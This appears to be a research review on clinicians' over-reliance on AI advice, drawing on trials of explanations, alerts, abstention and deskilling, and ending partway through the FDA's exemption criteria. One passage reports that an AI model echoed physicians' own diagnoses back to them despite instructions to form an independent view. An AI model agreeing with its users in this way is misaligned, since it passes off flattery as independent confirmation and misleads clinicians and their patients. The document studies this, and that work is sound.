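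Comparing existing studies can't show whether people trust readable alerts more than a language model. Students obeyed 64% of the false prescribing alerts, while CORA's users gave up 35% of their right answers. But the students were younger, were deciding whether to prescribe a drug rather than answering an exam question, and did not record an opinion before they saw the alert. Gaube and colleagues held the advice constant and changed only its supposed source, but they compared AI with a human expert, and neither showed its calculations.

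In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), Leroy, Lee and colleagues tested a system that combines a learned language model with written rules. The model labels sentences in a child's record with the official diagnostic criteria for autism, and the rules then count the criteria and suggest a diagnosis. The program underlines the labelled sentences in colour, so a clinician can see, for example, that "does not interact much with other children" counts towards a particular criterion, and can dispute the label or redo the count.

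Twenty-one clinicians each assessed two children with the system and two without. When its suggestion was wrong, trainees were never right, while clinicians who had completed their training were right two-thirds of the time. Judging from the reported percentages, this result rests on only about ten answers, four of them from trainees. With so few answers and no version of the system without the underlining for comparison, the study can't establish whether seeing the steps helped the trained clinicians. Seeing the sentences, labels and counting rule on the screen was not enough for the trainees to reject the wrong suggestion. They would have needed to recognise that a sentence did not describe autism, and they could not learn that from seeing where the program had put the label.

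## Do explanations help clinicians to reject wrong advice?

The trainees in the autism study could see which sentences the program had labelled, and they still accepted its wrong suggestions. People who recommend explanations expect a clinician who sees the reasons for a recommendation to notice when a reason is bad and reject the recommendation.

A doctor who sees a heat map highlight a chest drain can realise that the model has detected the treatment for a collapsed lung rather than the collapse itself, and look at the lung again. This works only if the explanation is faithful to how the model reached its answer. The fault must also be visible in the explanation, which it would not be if the model had ignored an important blood test. And the doctor needs enough medical knowledge to recognise the fault and enough time to look for it.

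An explanation can also make all of the advice more convincing, so that clinicians follow more right advice and more wrong advice. If the system is usually right, their average accuracy rises, although they have become no better at catching its mistakes. To tell these effects apart, researchers have to give people both right and wrong advice, with and without explanations. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, covers only cases with correct advice, so it can't show whether explanations help anyone to catch errors.

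### Heat maps that pointed to the fault

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, deliberately trained models to be biased and tested whether heat maps would help clinicians notice. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each participant was meant to assess two patients without AI, three with a standard model and three with a biased one. The researchers randomly chose which participants would see heat maps as well as predictions.

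Without AI, the participants had an accuracy of 73.0%. The table gives the change from this figure in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only about two of the 11 points of accuracy that clinicians lost to the biased models. The confidence interval for this improvement runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the maps may have prevented more than half of the loss or made it slightly worse. They clearly didn't prevent all of it, because the confidence interval for the loss with heat maps starts at 4.9 points.

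One biased model predicted a high probability of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. The heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, according to Malcom and Smith in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an article from the researchers' own university, the University of Michigan. Low bone density is not a sign of pneumonia, so in principle the fault was visible. But the ribs overlap the lungs on a chest X-ray, and a heat map shows only a location, so a clinician could mistake a bright patch over the ribs for a sign of pneumonia in the lung behind them. Sarah Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is meant to communicate.

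Heat maps may do little to improve accuracy even when the AI's advice is ordinary. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. An AI prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a heat map raised it to 88.5%, but this further improvement was not significant. The study was one of only eight (15.7%) that the review rated as having a low risk of bias.

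### Written reasons for right and wrong answers

A written explanation is easier to understand than a heat map, but it can also be more persuasive. In a 2025 preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues compared several kinds of explanation in experiments with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. Nature Medicine published the study in August 2026.

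The lay people judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a harmless mole or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI was right about 10 and wrong about two. Some participants saw only its prediction and confidence. Others also saw a heat map, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or written reasons from GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. The table shows how much the advice changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

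| Display | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The displays that helped most when the AI was right also did the most damage when it was wrong. One would expect this if the explanations made the AI more convincing without helping people to judge it. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays, but wrong advice did significantly more damage when it came with written reasons than when the prediction was shown alone.

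Compared with the prediction alone, written reasons raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. Because 10 of the 12 predictions were right, accuracy still rose by about 2.9 points overall, so the average doesn't show the harm done when the AI was wrong. If people had responded in the same way to a less accurate AI, written reasons would have lowered average accuracy once the AI was right less than about 58% of the time.

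The written reasons were also poorly suited to exposing mistakes, because GPT-4V wrote them to support the answer of a separate image network that had classified the photograph. When the network mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, GPT-4V cited the different shapes of the mole's two halves. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V rarely invented signs but often cited ones that were only partly present or hard to see. A lay reader had little chance of telling a weak sign from a strong one, and the text did not explain why the network had made its mistake.

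People with medical training can be persuaded in the same way. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each judged 80 images: 20 with no explanation, 20 with a heat map, 20 with text and 20 with both. The AI suggested one finding per image, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time.

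Accuracy over all the images did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with a heat map, and 7.3 points less accurate than with the two together. They agreed with the AI in 67.3% of cases when they saw text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. They liked text best and heat maps least, and thought the model with heat maps was less accurate, although all the models were equally accurate. A hospital that chose explanations by staff preference could therefore choose the kind that makes over-reliance worse.

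Kayser and colleagues also had three radiologists rate whether the information in each explanation was medically correct, which is separate from whether the explanation was faithful. An explanation can be largely correct even when the diagnosis is wrong. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding into the lungs, but the radiologists rated its explanation highly, and it misled participants into agreeing. Poor explanations of wrong advice were more useful because they could make people suspicious.

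When good explanations accompanied correct advice and poor ones accompanied wrong advice, text and heat maps together raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation. This is an encouraging sign that clinicians can make use of a good combination of evidence, but a hospital couldn't match explanations to advice in this way without already knowing whether the advice was right.

### Did the physicians catch the mistakes?

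The physicians in the skin study had a harder task than the lay people. They typed in up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 patients, and the AI was right for an average of 9.5 patients. Without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct in 11.5% of cases. AI advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points.

Wrong advice changed clinicians' accuracy by at most 2.1 points, whichever explanation they saw, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Physicians improved most with the prediction alone and least with written reasons, but the 8.1-point difference between the two was not significant either.

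In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an article from MIT, the study's lead author, Orson Xu, gives a reason for the physicians' resistance. He says that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, so they catch a bad explanation, whereas lay people may use it to form their opinion. This is plausible, but the results don't establish it. The physicians were right in only 11.5% of cases before seeing the AI's answer, so they had few correct diagnoses that wrong advice could change. If this rate also applied to the cases with wrong advice, each of the four groups gave only about 11 correct diagnoses in those cases. Accuracy also would not have changed when a physician replaced a wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis.

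A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task gives some support to Xu's view. Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they were right only in cases where the AI was right. The share of deferential participants was about seven percentage points higher among students than among physicians. Someone who ignored the AI but found the two or three cases where it was wrong too difficult would also count as deferential. But the students and physicians faced the same kind of cases, so difficulty alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

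One benefit of written reasons was that the physicians' confidence was a better guide to their accuracy than it was without AI, with a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08. Doctors who know when they are unsure might order another test or ask a colleague. The experiment allowed neither, so it could not show whether patients would benefit.

### Step-by-step reasons from a language model

In the skin study, a language model explained another model's answers, but a language model can also explain its own. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists each diagnose 20 published cases from a short description and images. One group had no help, and the others received GPT-4's advice in one of three formats.

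The first format was a short answer with little or no explanation. The second was a list of five possible diagnoses with a brief comment on each, like the lists doctors make to avoid settling on a diagnosis too soon. The third gave step-by-step reasons for one diagnosis. The table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4. The ranges depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was correct, and the figures for the list refer to the first diagnosis listed.

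| Format | GPT-4 right | Radiologists followed right advice | Radiologists followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasons | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists with step-by-step reasons were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help and 7.2 points more accurate than those with short answers. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasons helped radiologists to identify and correct GPT-4's errors. The table supports this only when step-by-step reasons are compared with the list. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasons as with short answers. They did better partly because they followed more of the right advice and partly because GPT-4 was right more often when it had to give reasons.

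The researchers tried to separate the effect of the format from the effect of the advice's accuracy. Step-by-step reasons had no significant advantage in cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, but this comparison excluded the cases where the formats differed most. Step-by-step reasons still had an advantage in a statistical model that used all the cases and adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. The advantage over a short answer remains uncertain because each group had between 23 and 30 radiologists.

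When GPT-4 had the right diagnosis, the radiologists followed it in 94.0% of cases with incorrect step-by-step reasons and 90.8% with correct ones. This is also puzzling if they were using the reasons to judge the diagnosis. They may have recognised the right diagnosis from the images and paid little attention to GPT-4's reasons. That would be good for the patient, but it would not be evidence that the reasons helped.

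The list did worst, although it offered alternatives. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that radiologists may treat the five named diagnoses as a complete set and stop considering others. However, GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong more often in this format, and some of the additional mistakes may have been in cases where the radiologists were also less sure.

### Seeing the advice first

Xu and colleagues also tested whether the timing of the advice matters by randomly assigning participants to answer before or after seeing it. Participants who saw the advice before answering then reconsidered each case with the advice hidden.

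Seeing the advice first made no significant difference to final accuracy for lay people (0.5 percentage points) or physicians (2.0 points). The paper's abstract nevertheless states that seeing wrong advice first led to worse outcomes in both groups. The proportion of deferential participants is better evidence for an effect of order. Among lay people, it was 8.4 points higher on average when the advice came first, but this difference was not significant. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, in the group with written reasons.

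*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, describes clinicians who saw the advice first as noticeably more likely to defer. That is strong wording for a result based on so few people. The 153 physicians were divided among eight combinations of explanation and order, about 19 in each, so an increase of 19 percentage points corresponds to three or four people. The final answers were also not quite comparable, because participants had the advice in front of them in one order and had to remember it in the other.

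Early advice can also help. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis, but made little difference when shown afterwards. If people follow early advice more closely, it may help them more when it is right and harm them more when it is wrong, as written reasons did for lay people.

### Information about the model's quality

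Developers can also tell clinicians how they trained and tested a model, without explaining individual predictions. *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (Hussain, Lam and colleagues, 2024) examined whether physicians wait for this information before relying on a model. The 32 participants chose between two unnamed treatments, red and blue, for 12 invented patients with multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. Half of the participants were residents in internal medicine, and the rest were in cancer and blood medicine.

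For each patient, the physicians first saw the results of a simulated clinical trial, which always favoured red. They then saw a simulated model's predictions for that patient. They chose again before reading how well the model had performed in tests and whether its training data had included similar patients.

Many physicians changed their minds at the second step. In one scenario, the model predicted that red would not prolong the patient's survival without progression, and 21 of the 32 physicians switched to blue. In another, it also predicted more side effects from red, and 28 switched. They switched before they knew anything about how the model was trained or tested. Hussain and colleagues interpret this as a tendency towards automation bias.

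The experiment can't show how many of these decisions were wrong, because the treatments were fictitious and there was no correct choice. A trial measures an average effect, so a well-tested model could be a good reason to treat a particular patient differently. But so many physicians switched without knowing whether the model was well tested, which is worrying.

Physicians also seldom switched back. In a third scenario, 23 physicians changed their choice after seeing the model's prediction, then learned that the model's training data had included no similar patients. Their confidence fell, but only three changed their choice again. Returning to the trial's preferred treatment was not clearly better, because this patient would also have been too ill to join the trial. In a similar scenario with a different prediction about side effects, nine physicians changed their choice after learning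 about the training data, so the information had some influence.

Physicians rated the model as more reliable after reading that its training data included similar patients, and less reliable after reading that the data did not. Yet most could not describe the tests they had just read about. They seem to have formed a general impression of quality, which may be enough to adjust their trust but not to judge whether the tests were sound.

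### Showing people the whole calculation

The clinicians in these experiments saw heat maps, similar photographs, generated text or facts about a model's quality. None of these let them repeat the model's calculation, as a nurse can with the early warning score. Interpretable models provide a faithful explanation of their own calculations, so the experiments on post hoc explanations don't settle whether interpretable models help people to catch mistakes.

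A direct test comes from outside medicine. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues report four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear regression. Some participants saw the model's weights, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two inputs (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight. The researchers chose models and apartments for which the predictions were almost always identical, so that the main difference was what people saw.

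People who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing what it would predict, so they evidently understood it. But for ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the eight-input model's predictions followed those. Following the model more closely would have made them more accurate, because its estimates were better than theirs.

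To test whether people noticed mistakes, the researchers included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model predicted too high a price because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who saw the model's weights could work out that the bathrooms alone added $1,050,000, yet they corrected the prediction less than people who did not see the weights. The researchers found the same result when they repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups did not differ significantly in how far they moved from the model's prediction.

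In this experiment the weights were faithful, the fault was visible, and most people know that an apartment with three bathrooms and one bedroom is odd. The participants seem to have missed the fault because they weren't paying enough attention. In the third experiment, people gave their own estimate before they saw the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the first two. In the fourth, a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual almost eliminated the disadvantage of seeing the weights. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the details of the model had distracted people from the apartment. The version with eight visible weights was the hardest to use, and in the first two experiments people who saw it made larger errors even on ordinary apartments.

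Clinicians may respond differently. The participants were lay people recruited online, and they had seen the model's predictions for only about 20 apartments before the unusual ones. A nurse who completes the same points table every day no longer has to study it and can look at the patient. Clinicians also know more about their patients than most people know about property in Manhattan. But the results are good evidence against the assumption that people who can read a model will catch more of its mistakes.

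The apartment test also involved a fault that is easy to overlook in a readable model. No weight was obviously wrong, and people had to notice that the model failed to compare bathrooms with bedrooms. A wrong input may be easier to spot. If someone enters a patient's pulse as 12 instead of 112, a completed points table shows the 12 beside the points assigned to it, whereas the total alone does not. A nurse could correct this error without knowing how the score was developed, but none of the experiments described here included one like it.

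## What reduces over-reliance without making clinicians ignore good advice?

Doctors dismiss most medication alerts, although these alerts are among the easiest automated advice to trace. An alert about warfarin and ibuprofen names both drugs and the danger, and a doctor can check the combination in a reference book. A remedy for over-reliance could worsen this under-reliance, because clinicians who learn to distrust software may also distrust it when it is right.

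### Overridden medication alerts

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), a systematic review of 23 studies, found that doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts, depending on the study. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reports an average override rate of 79.8% for drug interaction alerts.

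An override can be reasonable, for example if the patient has taken both drugs for years without trouble or the doctor plans extra blood tests. In many of the 23 studies, pharmacists or physicians judged whether overrides were appropriate by comparing the doctor's reason with the patient's chart and published guidelines. The table shows the results of one such study in outpatient care, by Nanji and colleagues. The last column is calculated from the other two.

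| Alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Alerts inappropriately overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77% | 92% | 6% |
| Drug interaction | 60% | 12% | 53% |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% | 48% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 69% |

Doctors overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts about equally often, but they were usually right to override the allergy alerts and usually wrong to override the kidney alerts. A hospital that counted only overrides would miss this difference. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only three reported the share of overrides that were appropriate or inappropriate.

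The share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95% across all the studies. In a hospital study, Nanji and colleagues judged 62% of the interaction overrides appropriate, compared with 12% in the outpatient study. Some of this variation may come from how reviewers treat common reasons such as "will monitor", which means little unless somebody checks that the doctor monitored the patient.

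Most alerts would prevent no harm even if doctors obeyed them. In an American analysis cited by Pharmaceutical Press, alerts on 279,476 prescriptions probably prevented 402 adverse drug effects (49 of them potentially serious), or about one for every 700 prescriptions. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined eight studies with 43,413 patients. Interaction alerts influenced what doctors prescribed but did not significantly reduce harm from interactions. The confidence interval runs from a 44% reduction in the odds of harm to a 34% increase, so a useful benefit remains possible.

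### Repeated alerts and workload

People often blame overrides on alert fatigue, which can mean either that clinicians receive more alerts than they have time to assess or that they gradually stop noticing an alert they have seen many times. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested both explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The records contained about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts.

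A typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any one of them, so a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders would accept 14% with one more per visit and about 10% with two more. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient within a year. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no difference.

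Ancker and colleagues found no sign that clinicians gradually stopped noticing alerts, as acceptance of six new reminders did not decline in the months after their introduction. However, they cite another study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Their own study was observational, and a clinician who dismisses a repeated reminder may have dealt with it the first time.

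These results suggest removing some alerts before trying to make clinicians obey the rest. The American Medical Informatics Association's *Best Practices for Reducing Unnecessary Medication Alerts* (2025) recommends limiting interaction alerts to severe risks and turning them off for drugs that doctors order together as a standard set. Because alerts come from written rules, a committee can choose which to delete. The committee would need to know which overrides were appropriate, because deleting the most frequently overridden alerts in the table above would remove the kidney alerts as well as the allergy alerts.

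### Judging a remedy by both errors

Suppose software gives 1,000 recommendations, and 900 are right. Clinicians follow 80% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. The hospital then warns them to be more careful, and both rates fall by 10 percentage points.

| | Followed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right (900) | 720 → 630 | 180 → 270 (under-reliance) |
| Advice wrong (100) | 60 → 50 (over-reliance) | 40 → 50 |

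The warning prevents 10 cases of over-reliance and adds 90 of under-reliance. It would look like a success in an experiment that included only wrong advice. If both errors did equal harm, a remedy for this system would break even only if it reduced how often clinicians follow wrong advice by nine times as many percentage points as it reduced how often they follow right advice. In practice, the harm depends on the case. Rejecting a right recommendation may do no damage if the clinician's own plan is nearly as good, while following a wrong one may kill the patient.

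In a 2010 randomized trial with 1,981 clinicians, Strom and colleagues tested an alert meant to stop doctors from prescribing warfarin together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that increases warfarin's effect. The alert, which almost completely blocked the order, worked in 57% of cases, compared with 14% under the hospital's usual practice. But the researchers ended the trial early because four patients had to wait for a drug they needed. The rule was sound for most patients, but the block made it harder for doctors to prescribe the combination when a patient was an exception.

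### Recording one's own judgment first

Clinicians who write down an answer before they see the advice can compare the two, and a disagreement may prompt them to look at the case again. In the apartment experiments, people who first gave their own estimate were better at correcting the model's mistakes. But the dermatology physicians who used CORA also answered first, and they still gave up about a third of their right answers when its advice was wrong.

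In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether the advice was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Recording an answer seems to make people more attached to it, which helps only if the answer is good. The extra step didn't slow the radiologists down, probably because they would have had to look for the same findings anyway.

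### Changing when the AI gives its opinion

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared consulting a language model before answering with consulting it afterwards. Seventy American physicians, almost all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. One group gave each case to a version of GPT-4 with special instructions, read its diagnoses and suggested next steps, and then answered. The other group answered first using ordinary references, then gave the system the case and their answers, and could revise those answers. In both groups, the system could produce a table comparing its diagnoses with the physician's, with arguments for and against each.

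| | AI first | Physician first |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 85% | 82% (75% before seeing the AI) |
| Time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |

The difference in scores was not significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.1 to 16). Order also made no significant difference to overall accuracy in the dermatology study.

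The physicians who answered first took about a minute longer per case. Six of them did not follow the procedure, for example by giving the system the case without their own answers. Excluding those six, the difference was 92 seconds and statistically significant. Some clinicians would probably also skip this step on a busy ward.

Everett and colleagues did not plant errors in the AI's advice, so the trial can't show whether seeing the AI before or after answering protects better against wrong advice. The system scored 87% on its own, and physicians who follow such a system more closely will usually do better. If seeing the AI first made physicians more deferential, we would therefore expect them to do better on the final diagnosis, as they did. Among the physicians who answered first, scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI and fell in 12. Some of the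 improvement may come from having a second look at the case, since no group reconsidered its answers without AI.

The trial also revealed a problem with showing the physician's answers to the AI. Everett and colleagues checked 29 cases from each group and found that the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the AI had received the physician's answers, but in only 3% when it had not. They had instructed the AI to ignore those answers while forming its own assessment. A physician could mistake this agreement for independent confirmation. Developers could prevent the problem with ordinary software that withholds the physician's answers from the AI until it has produced its own.

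### Accuracy reminders and confidence signals

Clinicians can't check every recommendation with equal care, so it may help to show them which ones are most likely to be wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint. They randomly divided 72 physicians into two groups and gave them six written cases, with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 that they could consult. The researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

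One group of physicians saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is encouraging, especially because the signals came with no explanation of how ChatGPT had reached its recommendations. They may have worked like the note in the apartment experiment, where people read that an apartment was unusual and had to work out for themselves why the prediction was wrong. But an average over all six cases doesn't show how the signals affected clinicians' handling of right and wrong advice separately. If the signals helped only with the three flawed cases, the gain on those was about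 15 points. A gain of 20 points on the flawed cases and a loss of five on the sound ones would have produced almost the same average.

The ratings may also be less reliable in a hospital. The three other models have a good chance of detecting an error that a researcher has inserted into ChatGPT's text, but they may miss ChatGPT's own errors, because models trained on similar texts can share the same errors. A green light next to a wrong recommendation could then do more harm than no light. The design also does not show whether the benchmark figure contributed anything, because the same physicians saw both signals. A physician can read a traffic light in a moment, but a red one is useful only if there is time to work through the case again.

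Other displays have had mixed results. Strong and colleagues found 53 studies that prominently featured explanations or signs of uncertainty. Of these, 38 reported better understanding or accuracy, and 22 found that the format mattered and that some formats increased mental effort or over-reliance. These counts add up to more than 53, so some studies must have found both.

### Training and forced deliberation

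Training alone appears insufficient. A 20-hour course on language models did not prevent the harm from flawed advice in the 44-physician trial described by NEJM Clinician. The traffic-light trial required at least 10 hours of similar instruction, according to its registration, so the signals improved scores among physicians who were already trained. Neither trial included untrained physicians, so the courses may still have helped somewhat.

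Experiencing the system's mistakes may work better than being told about them. In a 2008 experiment by Bahner and colleagues, 24 engineering students learned to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated diagnostic aid. Those who saw the aid fail during training later checked more of the relevant information before accepting its diagnosis, though still not all of it. Although the setting was very different from a hospital ward, the result suggests that a hospital should let staff practise on cases where its own software was wrong. The training should also include cases where the software was right but looked wrong, because practising only on errors could teach staff to reject all its advice.

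A developer can also build a pause into the software. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three such designs in *To Trust or to Think*, an online experiment with 199 people who chose ingredients to make meals healthier. Depending on the design, people had to request the AI's suggestion, make their own choice before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and its explanation immediately. People disliked the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more than others.

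The clinicians in Ancker and colleagues' study typically received around 5,000 reminders and drug alerts a year, so a 30-second wait for each would add up to over 40 hours. Hospitals could reserve the pause for high-risk decisions. The pause is also more likely to help if clinicians can use it to check the advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, cites evidence that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. A short protocol has the advantage of being easy to check, since a nurse can recalculate an early warning score in well under a minute.

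### Systems that abstain when unsure

If a model makes most of its mistakes when it is uncertain, developers can have it withhold its recommendations in those cases. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI CONSILIUM*, cite research in which this made diagnoses from medical text more reliable. But clinicians also lose some good advice. Suppose the system in the earlier example, with 100 wrong recommendations in 1,000, withholds the 200 it is least sure of, and 60 of those are wrong. Clinicians would avoid 60 bad recommendations but lose 140 good ones. Only 5% of the remaining recommendations would be wrong, so clinicians might also check them less carefully.

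In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025), Jabbour and colleagues studied how clinicians respond to an AI system that sometimes withholds its predictions. They asked 259 clinicians to diagnose and treat hospital patients in written cases. The clinicians' accuracy was 66% without AI and 56% when they saw inaccurate predictions. When the system withheld those predictions and told the clinicians it had abstained, their accuracy was 64%.

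Abstaining therefore prevented most of the damage to accuracy, but clinicians made different mistakes. Compared with clinicians who had no AI, those told that the system had abstained missed 18% more diagnoses and 35% more treatments. They may have taken the abstention as a sign that the patient had nothing clearly wrong. This would be a kind of omission error, even though the system gave no wrong advice. A hospital could try to prevent it with a clearer message, such as "no prediction: assess as usual", but would need to test it.

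Abstaining also doesn't help when a model is confidently wrong. The pneumonia networks had learned from many records that patients with asthma usually survived, so there was no statistical reason for their predictions about these patients to be uncertain. A rule-based protocol can abstain more simply, because its developers can state which patients it does not cover. The early warning score, for example, excludes pregnant patients and those under 16. Anyone can check these exclusions, but they cover only the exceptions the developers thought of.

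### Does the human check last?

Most of these remedies assume that clinicians can still judge a case without help. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined whether this ability declines. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the screen. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used the software. The 19 doctors in the study had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

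| Patients with at least one adenoma found | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI | 28.4% of 795 | – |
| Three months after AI | 22.4% of 648 | 25.3% of 734 |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). A decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patient differences such as age and sex.

The study was observational. Nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with or without the software over the whole period, so something else may have changed at the same time. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been busier. Even with AI, they found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had in the earlier period without it. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have begun to search less carefully, with the software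 making up for only part of the loss.

Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, and a change in attention seems at least as plausible. Troya and colleagues (2022) found that people's eyes moved less while watching colonoscopy videos when software marked the growths. Doctors who get used to waiting for a mark may search less actively on days without the software. If so, they might recover quickly once they noticed the habit, whereas a lost skill would require new training. The Polish study did not follow its doctors long enough to distinguish between these explanations.

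Later evidence of lasting harm to clinicians' skills is still thin, as Sánchez noted. Outside medicine, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) reports a randomized experiment that Shen and Tamkin did at Anthropic, in which 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar programming tool. Those who could use an AI assistant scored 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. Because the experiment was about acquiring a skill rather than losing one, it is a more direct concern for trainees than for the doctors in Poland. A junior radiologist who has always worked with AI may never develop the judgment that helped the very experienced radiologists reject some of its mistakes.

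Software design may make a difference. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly 1,000 Turkish school students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. In a later exam without AI, students who had practised with an ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than those who had practised without one. A version that gave hints written with teachers' help instead of answers largely avoided this loss. A teaching hospital could have trainees commit to a diagnosis before the software shows its own, and accept the extra minute per case as part of their education.

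Hospitals can also check whether their clinicians' unaided performance is declining, but only if clinicians regularly work without the software. The Polish centres could compare detection rates because doctors still did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI after its introduction. A hospital that uses AI in every examination cannot make this comparison and may discover how well its staff work alone only when the software fails.

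## What do regulators require clinicians to be able to review?

In the United States, some decision support software is exempt from medical device regulation if clinicians can check the basis for its advice. Congress created this exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains how it interprets the law in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). This guidance replaced a 2022 version in January 2026. It is not legally binding, but it shows developers which products the agency intends to regulate.

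A developer may need FDA clearance or approval before selling a device, depending on the device's risk. Exempt software needs neither, and its developer can decide, without asking the FDA, that the exemption applies. The exemption therefore leaves clinicians to catch mistakes that the FDA might otherwise have looked for.

### Four conditions for the exemption

Software has to meet all four of these conditions, which the FDA calls criteria:

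1. **Inputs.** It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an electrocardiograph.
2. **Medical information.** It displays, analyses or prints information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines and published studies.
3. **Recommendations.** It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
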